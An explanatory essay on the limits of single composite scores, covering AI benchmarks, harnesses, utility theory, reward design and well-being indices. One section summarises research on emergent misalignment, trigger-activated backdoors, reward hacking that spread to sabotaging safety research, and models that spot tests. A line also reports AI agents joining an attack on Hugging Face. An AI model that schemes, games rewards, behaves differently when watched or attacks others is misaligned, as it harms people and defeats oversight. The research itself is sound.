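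Refusals raise a similar problem. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of difficult work in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters lowered both scores, and Astra comes first if the three fields where the filters intervened are left out. A refusal is a failure for a biologist who needs the work done, but not for someone who wants to know what the model is able to do.

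### A safety score with several parts

A separate safety score distinguishes safety from ability, but it can also combine different kinds of behaviour. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages results from five sets of test questions. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether any of these sets measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four sets looked suitable, but three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to study.

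The audit used 81 models' responses to 398 HarmBench requests. Of the requests, 199 ask directly for something harmful, 99 put the request inside a longer text, and 100 ask for copyrighted material. Two AI judges had rated every response, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks.

They then set aside a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest, doing this for five different splits. When the analysis assumed that each AI model had one refusal ability, its best version gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of about 72%. Assuming three abilities, one for each type of request, raised this to 77% and improved the predictions in all five splits.

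The three abilities are related but not interchangeable. Refusing direct requests correlated with refusing embedded ones at 0.79, while refusing copyright requests correlated with the other two at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright differs because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text in training. Whether it would help someone build a weapon depends on other things.

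Two invented models show how much the total can hide:

| | Harmful requests passed (of 298) | Copyright requests passed (of 100) | Total (of 398) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 268 | 40 | 308 |
| Second model | 228 | 80 | 308 |

Two models both score 77%, but the first fails on 30 harmful requests and the second on 70. In the overall score, the second model's better record on copyright makes up for its 40 additional dangerous answers.

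Mixing types of request may also create apparent differences between companies. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, the two groups differed on 13 requests. When they matched the models on refusal ability for the relevant type of request, only one difference remained. But this second comparison could have hidden some real differences, because it estimated ability from the same requests it was testing.

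The 81 models are not a random sample. OpenAI made 21 of them and Anthropic 11, and models from the same company share training methods, so they aren't fully independent. The AI judges may have made mistakes, and the audit covers one release of one leaderboard. The audit is good evidence that one number is too few for these models, but it doesn't establish how many are needed, because seven abilities, one for each subject, predicted about as well as three. Since HarmBench already labels its requests by type, the leaderboard could publish separate scores without any new tests.

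### The software around the model

A language model on its own only produces output. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a *harness*, software that describes the current situation to the model, carries out the actions in its output and controls how much of the earlier steps its input includes. A test score therefore measures the combined performance of the model and the harness.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much difference the harness can make. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses:

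- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. A model can carry forward the notes it chooses to write.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting:

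| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the score is 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, partly because the score there is already close to 100%. Adding a fixed number of points therefore can't correct for the harness.

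OpenAI had described the likely cause in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own tests of Astra.

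ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what customers get. Averaging the two maximum-effort scores would give 80.7%, which doesn't measure the model's performance in either setup.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a worse mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which fixes most of the problem.

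### Behaviour outside the test

Models with the same score in the same harness can still behave differently on new material. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but differ in ways that matter elsewhere.

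They illustrate the idea with an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, the early growth rate is the rate at which each case infects others minus the rate at which people recover. Two diseases can therefore start in the same way and end very differently:

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per case per day, at first | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Recoveries per case per day | 0.1 | 0.4 |
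| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of people eventually infected | 94% | 58% |

A forecaster who has only the first weeks of data can't tell A from B, even with perfect counts. Measuring how quickly patients recover would help.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition. They trained dozens of copies of a model on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their results varied much more on distorted ones, such as pixelated photographs. Models that detect eye disease also differed on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data.

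Those models each did one narrow job, but rankings of modern AI agents can be just as unreliable on new tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. On planning, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69, though the hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. On carrying out the tasks, the correlation among 13 teams was −0.13. With so few teams, the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.64 and 0.45. This gives little reason to trust the public ranking for carrying out tasks, though it doesn't show that better public scores predict worse hidden ones.

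Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. One reason is that the models perceive images poorly. Which tasks are chosen matters within software too. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

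Everyday work may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length, because an expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer would. Correcting for that tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark estimates three to four times too long. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures himself, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

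METR has responded by widening its tests. It published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A score based only on programming would not have shown this weakness.

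### Narrow training with broad effects

Extra training on one subject can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, with some recommending harmful acts or saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

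A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class behaved normally, so the insecure code alone didn't cause the change. Betley and colleagues think the apparent intention behind the code made the difference. The misaligned model still refused most direct requests for harmful help, so a refusal benchmark would have missed much of the problem.

In another version, the model gave misaligned answers only if the prompt contained a particular trigger. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. A test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of never including it, so the model would probably get a perfect score.

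Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters.

These researchers chose harmful training data on purpose. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) came closer to ordinary training. It described to a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained the model on real tasks where such cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage AI safety research. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversational tests, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted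 on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehavior.

Good behaviour in one kind of test is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, though this does not show that a typical commercial model is secretly misaligned. Developers can fill a known gap by adding a test for it, such as one for sabotage in programming tasks, but neither a composite score nor a full profile can cover a situation that nobody has thought to test.

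### Groups of agents

Most benchmarks test a single agent, but companies increasingly use several together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements. Teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent in financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at once. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent in a planning task where each step depends on the previous one.

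The single-agent score was still useful. Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents brought little benefit or did harm. But this is a tendency, and predicting a team's result also requires knowing the task and how the agents share the work. Short tests can also hide differences between arrangements. Patel and colleagues describe two ways of dividing work among agents that had similar scores on single requests but differed 4.2-fold in how long they took to answer follow-up requests, because of how they reused earlier results.

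Groups can also have biases that their members don't. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). In each round, two agents from a group chose names from a list and earned points if they chose the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. The groups soon agreed on a name, and some names won far more often than others, even when individual agents had initially shown no preference between them. The bias came from how agents reacted to earlier matches and mismatches, so testing each agent before it interacted with others would not have revealed it.

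A more capable agent may be a worse partner. Suppose four agents play a *public goods game*. Each starts with 20 points, and every point they put into a shared pot becomes 1.6 points, which the four split equally. An agent therefore loses 0.6 points for each point it contributes, although the group as a whole gains.

| | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
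| All four contribute everything | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute everything | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

Selecting agents by their individual scores would favour those that keep their money, just as selecting hens by the number of eggs each lays favours aggressive ones. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a game of this kind. Models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, often failed to sustain cooperation, while some ordinary models cooperated well. The game is much simpler than real office work, so this doesn't mean that reasoning models generally cooperate poorly at work.

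Group behaviour can also cause harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

A score for the whole group can include these interactions, as a cage's total egg production does, but it applies only to that group. If a company doubles the number of agents, replaces one model or lets the agents send each other messages, it has to measure again.

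### Why models are easier to study than markets

Models are easier to experiment on than markets and ecosystems, so the comparison makes them look harder to understand than they are. A developer can copy a model exactly, change one thing and run the same test again. ARC Prize needed only twelve sets of runs to show how the harness and reasoning effort affected Astra's score. The ecologists who added bass to a lake had to use a neighbouring lake for comparison, and no two lakes are identical. Nobody can replay the stock market of October 2026 without index funds, and an economist can't vary interest rates and company profits separately to see which one moved an index.

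Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns in this activity linked to misaligned answers. Strengthening one of these patterns made the answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between share prices. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour.

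The advantage is smaller for outsiders, who usually can't inspect a commercial model's parameters or hidden reasoning. Reruns also repeat whatever is unrealistic about a test. METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the setting looks fake. Running such a test a hundred times may precisely measure how a model behaves in tests without showing how it behaves elsewhere. Once millions of people use a model, their habits and other companies' software become part of the system, and developers can't rerun what happened among those users by copying the model.

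## When one number is enough, and what to report when it is not

The case for a single number is strongest when people have many measurements and must compare options as wholes. A company can't foresee everything an AI model will do among millions of users, but it still has to choose a model or do without one. Employers choosing among applicants and ministers dividing a budget are in the same position.

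### Why a choice calls for a ranking

The best-known argument for a single number comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. It makes four assumptions about a person's preferences, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out in mathematical form:

1. Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
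2. Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four hold, we can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, such that the person always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a patient gives full health a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a permanent limp and an operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death, the limp has a utility of 0.9. A treatment with a 50% chance of full health, a 45% chance of a limp and a 5% chance of death has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.905, so she should narrowly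 prefer it to the certain limp.

Utility applies to whole outcomes, so it can reflect any interaction between their parts. The theorem doesn't specifically support adding up components with fixed weights. It also doesn't determine how bad a limp is for the patient, because the 0.9 comes from her own answer.

People were sceptical of the theorem at first because of its independence assumption, but the claim that a person can rank any set of options depends on completeness. Being indifferent between two options is different from being unable to rank them. Someone who is indifferent between a career in medicine and one in music should choose medicine if it pays €500 a year more. Many people who can't decide between the two would still be undecided after such an offer, so they were not indifferent.

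In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann called completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options, perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He showed that without it, one can still assign utilities so that whenever she prefers A to B, A has the higher number. But A may also have the higher number when she can't rank the two, so a higher number doesn't always reflect a preference.

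The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that a rational choice doesn't require a complete ranking. He used the story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Either haystack is better than starving, so the donkey should eat one of them. For Sen, it is enough to choose an option that is not worse than any other available one.

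### Simple sums against expert judgement

Even people who agree on what they want often combine measurements badly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared experts' predictions with weighted sums of the same information. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the actual result, and the regression weights are those that fitted one set of cases best, tested on other cases:

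| Result to predict | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient is psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
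| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every study. Dawes and a colleague also tried 10,000 sets of random positive weights in each study. On average, these did better than the judges in the first four studies and equally well in the fifth. The comparison for the professors' ratings is weaker than the others because the admissions committee's judgements were usable for only 23 of the 111 students.

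The formula can be as simple as one subtraction. To predict whether couples were happy, Dawes subtracted how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns researchers to ask couples about the relationship before they start counting, because counting can provoke a crisis; one woman filed for divorce after comparing her two totals.

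The exact weights matter so little because different sums of the same components tend to agree. If X and Y are standardised, meaning that they have the same average and spread, and *r* is their correlation, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

Suppose one score gives X twice the weight of Y, and another gives Y twice the weight of X. If X and Y have equal variance, the correlation between the two scores is 0.8 when X and Y are uncorrelated and 0.93 when their correlation, *r*, is 0.5. It drops to 0.5 when *r* is −0.5, so the weights matter much more when the components are negatively correlated.

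Equal weights can outperform regression weights because regression also fits random variation in a small sample. Dawes reports that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per component to do better than equal weights. Both methods need components on a common scale, as the flats did.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which things to look at and bad at combining them. His method depends on the first skill, because somebody has to choose components for which a higher value predicts a consistently better or worse outcome, whatever the values of the others. Test scores do this for later grades. A sum with fixed weights would go badly wrong for a gene variant that helps when another gene is present and harms without it.

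The predictions were also far from perfect, since a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only 23% of the variance in the professors' ratings. One dean dismissed a choice between correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 by saying that twice nothing is nothing. Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown that the remaining variance could be predicted.

### Combine to decide, keep separate to understand

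Industrial psychologists spent decades arguing about whether to combine measures of job performance. Dailey reviews the dispute in *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development* (1990). Supporters of a composite pointed out that an employer has to combine the measures somehow to make a decision, and that an explicit formula is more consistent than an impression. Some wanted to convert every measure into dollars, but many kinds of success have no obvious price.

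Their opponents objected that a total is hard to interpret when its components are barely correlated. Raymond Cattell's example was that ten men and two bottles of beer can't be added to give the same total as two men and ten bottles. Edwin Ghiselli argued that even simple jobs have no general factor of performance that a total could measure.

Schmidt and Kaplan, in *Composite vs. Multiple Criteria* (1971), traced the disagreement to different goals. People who wanted a composite were trying to choose good employees, while people who wanted separate measures were trying to understand what makes someone good at a job. Schmidt and Kaplan recommended that employers combine the measures to decide whom to hire, even if the measures are uncorrelated, and that researchers study how a hiring test relates to each measure.

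Suppose a test of giving change has a correlation of 0.4 with a bank teller's accuracy and 0 with politeness to customers. If accuracy and politeness are uncorrelated and count equally toward a total performance score, the test's correlation with that score is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. That figure helps the bank decide whether the test is worth its cost, but only the separate correlations show that the bank needs another way to find polite tellers.

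Dailey tried the combined approach with 157 bank tellers and five measures, including customer complaints and cash shortages. Different weighting methods produced totals that measured different things, and the separate results were essential for understanding each total. The psychologist Patricia Smith disagreed that employers need both, and thought they should use a composite to find a good all-round employee and separate measures when they have a specific need.

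*The Criterion Domain*, a textbook chapter, still describes much the same problem: performance has several dimensions, but a decision to hire or reject requires some overall evaluation. The chapter also compares the weights employers use for promotions with those they use for dismissals. A total that suits one decision may therefore be wrong for another about the same person.

### Whether any goal fits into one reward

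In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the *reward*. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They said this single number could represent a weighted combination of objectives, as well as different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions for special cases.

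*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, disputes this. It argues that one number can't account for some aspects of human, animal and machine intelligence, and that AI systems should keep their objectives separate. It also argues that training a powerful system on a single reward creates an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if it makes the system intelligent.

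The simplest kind of reward, called *Markov*, depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

Suppose a robot visits two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and should press a different colour in each, with either order equally good. Each of the four buttons earns a fixed reward, and a sequence's score is the sum of its two rewards. The scores for red-blue and blue-red have the same sum as the scores for red-red and blue-blue, because each pair of sequences uses every button once. The two right sequences therefore can't both score higher than the two wrong ones. The value of the second press depends on the first, and a sum of fixed rewards leaves out that interaction. The designer can fix this by recording the first colour as part of the robot's situation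 in the second room.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward can represent a goal. The preferences behind the goal have to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four assumptions and one more, which concerns time. If two sequences of events get the same extra first step, the difference in value between them must be multiplied by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. The value of a sequence is then

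value = reward for the first step + factor × value of the rest

For example, suppose two sequences are worth 10 and 6. Adding a first step with a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.5 changes their values to 6 and 4, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.

Some ordinary goals don't meet these conditions. Suppose a company wants its self-driving taxi to earn as much as possible while using at most 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy a day on average:

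| Daily plan | Average earnings | Average energy use | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500 | 80 kWh | yes |
| B | €700 | 120 kWh | no |
| Coin toss between A and C | €450 | 70 kWh | yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | €550 | 90 kWh | yes |

Plan C earns €400 and uses 60 kWh. The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit, but it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. That violates independence, so no single reward can represent the company's preferences among all these plans.

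Charging the taxi for its energy doesn't solve the problem either. At €4 per kWh, the taxi would choose B every day and break the limit. At €6, it would choose C every day and earn only €400. At €5, all three plans would be equally good. The best the company can do with these plans is to average €600 at 100 kWh, for instance by alternating between A and B. None of these charges makes that mixture better for the taxi than every plan alone.

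Bowling and colleagues therefore reduce the claim that one reward is enough to the question of whether a goal meets the five conditions, without confirming or refuting the claim itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the claim has to reject goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. The theorem also covers only whether a suitable reward exists, so a designer may still write down the wrong one by leaving out an attribute that is hard to measure.

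### Ways to compare without exact weights

People who don't want to commit themselves to one set of weights have several alternatives. To see what each can do, suppose four people apply for a job at a bank, which scores them out of 100 for arithmetic, writing and dealing with customers. The last three columns show their totals under different weights, in that order:

| Applicant | Arithmetic | Writing | Customers | Equal weights | 70%, 20%, 10% | 20%, 70%, 10% |
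|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Q | 90 | 70 | 60 | 73.3 | 83 | 73 |
| R | 60 | 90 | 70 | 73.3 | 67 | 82 |
| S | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 66 | 61 |

The bank could look at the *profile*, the three separate scores. The profile loses no information and shows what training each person would need, but the bank still has to hire someone. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, makes this objection to dashboards of social progress. If people who read a dashboard make consistent decisions, those decisions imply a ranking that a numerical formula can represent, so the readers have combined the indicators without publishing how.

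If the bank hires Q instead of P and its reasoning amounts to a weighted sum, it must have given arithmetic more than half of the weight. The bank may never have stated that weight, and the rejected applicant can't check it. Dawes's evidence suggests that people combine scores unreliably in their heads, which makes the problem worse. However, a single decision shows only a limit on the weights, and if people are inconsistent, there is no fixed formula to infer. The person hiring may also know something that none of the three scores measures.

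A second approach is to set minimum scores. If the bank requires at least 65 on everything, only P qualifies, and no strength in arithmetic can compensate for being bad with customers. A minimum works well when a low value is unacceptable in itself, as with a bridge's strength. But a small change in the minimum can have a large effect. With a minimum of 60, P, Q and R all qualify, and raising it to 61 excludes both Q and R. Using many minimums together can also exclude most good applicants. An applicant with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

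*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) combines profiles with minimums. It proposes grading AI systems from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, such as capability, fairness and safety. A system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of tests gets 0 for safety, whatever its other safety results. If a decision requires a total, the evaluators must justify the weights for the intended use and declare them before seeing the scores, so that they can't choose weights to favour a system they already like.

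The rule for unsafe actions limits only the safety grade. A system that scores 0 on safety and 4 on each of the other seven dimensions would still average 3.5 with equal weights, halfway between "good" and "excellent". Anyone who calculates such an average therefore has to reject unsafe systems separately. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested their framework across real uses.

Dominance requires no weights. P and Q each beat S on all three scores, so the bank can reject S without deciding what matters most. But dominance doesn't rank P, Q and R against each other, because in every pair, each has at least one higher score than the other. R doesn't dominate S either, because S is better at arithmetic.

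This can lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose the bank has offered the job to Q and switches to R, since neither dominates the other. If it then switches from R to S for the same reason, it ends up with someone worse than Q in every way. It can avoid this by remembering the candidates it gave up and never accepting anyone whom one of them dominates.

Dominance also settles fewer comparisons as the number of components grows. If two options have random, independent scores on *n* components, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/2ⁿ. That is 25% for three components, 0.2% for ten, and about one in a billion for 31, the number of indicators on the dashboard a UN expert group proposed in 2026. Real components are usually correlated, so dominance is more common than this, but it rarely produces a full ranking.

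Still, it can remove many bad options. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more effectively, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Dawes recounts how two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policy makers what a bullet should do and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points. The policy makers couldn't agree on weights, so the psychologists used equal ones. The winning bullet was better at stopping attackers than the one the police had been using and less likely to cause serious injury, and both sides accepted it. For all but eight of the bullets, another bullet was at least as good on every point and better on at least one, so any sensible formula would have chosen one of those eight.

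When dominance leaves several options, the bank can ask which weights would make each of them win. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights for arithmetic, writing and customers. Q's total minus P's is 10w₁ − 10w₂ − 20w₃, so

- Q beats P only if w₁ is greater than w₂ + 2w₃
- R beats P only if w₂ is greater than 2w₁ + w₃

Both can't be true at once, so P always comes first or second. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, P would win two-thirds of the time, and Q and R a sixth of the time each. The bank may not need that assumption. If everyone agrees that each skill deserves at least 20% of the weight, neither Q nor R can beat P. Q can tie with P only if arithmetic gets 60% of the weight, and R only if writing does.

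Ranges of weights suit people whose preferences are incomplete. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, 2004) proved that, under a slightly stronger continuity assumption, such preferences correspond to a set of utility formulas. The person prefers A to B exactly when every formula in the set ranks A above B. The drawback is that someone has to choose the range. If the bank allowed weights as low as 10%, Q and R could each beat P again.

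### A ranking of AI models under two sets of weights

The same test can be applied to published scores. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) measures how ten AI models treat the people who use them, using 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks. Positive criteria describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to think for themselves, and negative criteria describe harmful behaviour, such as discouraging them from seeing friends. An AI model played the user in 48,540 conversations, and another judged whether the model being tested had met the criterion.

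The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculated each model's results in two ways, once with every conversation counting equally and once with every benchmark counting equally. The order for helpful behaviour stayed the same. For avoiding harm, the top five were:

| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Equal weight per benchmark |
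|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Luna fell from second to fourth, although less than one percentage point separates those places in the last column. Terra came first under both methods and stayed ahead of Luna on avoiding harm whichever single benchmark the researchers left out. Its 0.2-point lead over Luna on helpful behaviour reversed when they left out either of two large benchmarks. A reader can therefore rely on Terra's lead over Luna in avoiding harm, but not in helpful behaviour.

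Neither weighting is neutral. Two of the benchmarks contain 183 of the 349 negative criteria, so they account for more than half of the result when conversations count equally. When benchmarks count equally, a benchmark with one negative criterion has as much influence as one with 109.

The overall ranking also hides individual strengths. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth for helpful behaviour but first on the positive criteria of a benchmark for creative work. On financial questions, the models' order was closer to the reverse of their order on most other benchmarks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore treat the results for separate benchmarks and criteria as the main finding.

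Their public website still shows an overall grade alongside grades for particular kinds of behaviour. In one comparison, Luna gets a B− for a score of 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69, so the letter grades make a gap of 0.02 look like a difference in quality. The grades for particular behaviours are more useful to a parent or a school because they show that Luna is better at avoiding toxic language, while Sonnet is better at avoiding sexual and intimate behaviour.

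All these figures measure behaviour in simulated conversations, not what happens to real users. The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, and the experts considered only 20 of 33 sets of examples adequate tests of the corresponding criteria. Reporting the results separately lets readers see which criteria to distrust, though it doesn't correct such errors.

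### British experience with indices and dashboards

Britain's Office for National Statistics designed its national Health Index to give one number for the health of an area while also showing how the underlying measures combine. When the government was consulting on such an index, the Health Foundation, a charity, preferred a set of measures but also saw a case for one headline figure, such as the share of people in good health. That figure doesn't require weighting unlike things against each other, although someone has to define good health.

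The UK also has an official dashboard of national well-being. A paper published by Social Justice Ireland (2022) builds an experimental index from part of it, using a method that Bhutan adapted for its Gross National Happiness Index. The method starts by counting the areas of life in which each person reaches a minimum.

An index of this kind can contain information that a dashboard of averages lacks. Suppose two towns each have 100 people, of whom 30 are in poor health and 30 have low incomes. In one town they are the same 30 people, and in the other they are 60 different people. A dashboard shows 30% for each problem in both towns. An index that counts each person's problems before averaging can show that 30 people in the first town have both problems and nobody in the second town does.

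British statisticians use composites more narrowly for public services. The Productivity Institute's *Public sector productivity measurement* describes how the ONS adjusts the number of medical treatments for survival, health gains, waiting times and patients' experiences. Without the adjustment, a hospital that treated more people could look more productive even if more of them died.

Heys (2024) reviews these British cases, along with new measures of income that cover more than GDP, in *Composite Indices*, a set of slides for UN statisticians. He concludes that a composite is valuable when its weights represent society's preferences. He lists possible sources for such weights, including market prices, how people spend their time, surveys of what people prefer, and the *WELLBY*, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. At the slides' rate of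 £13,000 per WELLBY, a park that raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people by a tenth of a point for a year is worth £1.3 million.

Fleurbaey doubts that a society can agree on one set of weights, because people disagree about what makes someone well off and how much priority the worst off should have. He would publish several indices, one for each major view of a good society, and a dashboard to explain each of them. One formula he recommends averages people's well-being using the same family of means that Fourati used to score AI models, with a number ρ that sets how much inequality matters.

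Suppose two people in one village each have a well-being score of 50, while two in another have 20 and 90. When ρ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, and the unequal village leads by 55 to 50. When ρ is 2, it gives the harmonic mean, and the equal village leads by 50 to 33. Publishing both results shows readers that the ranking depends on their view of inequality.

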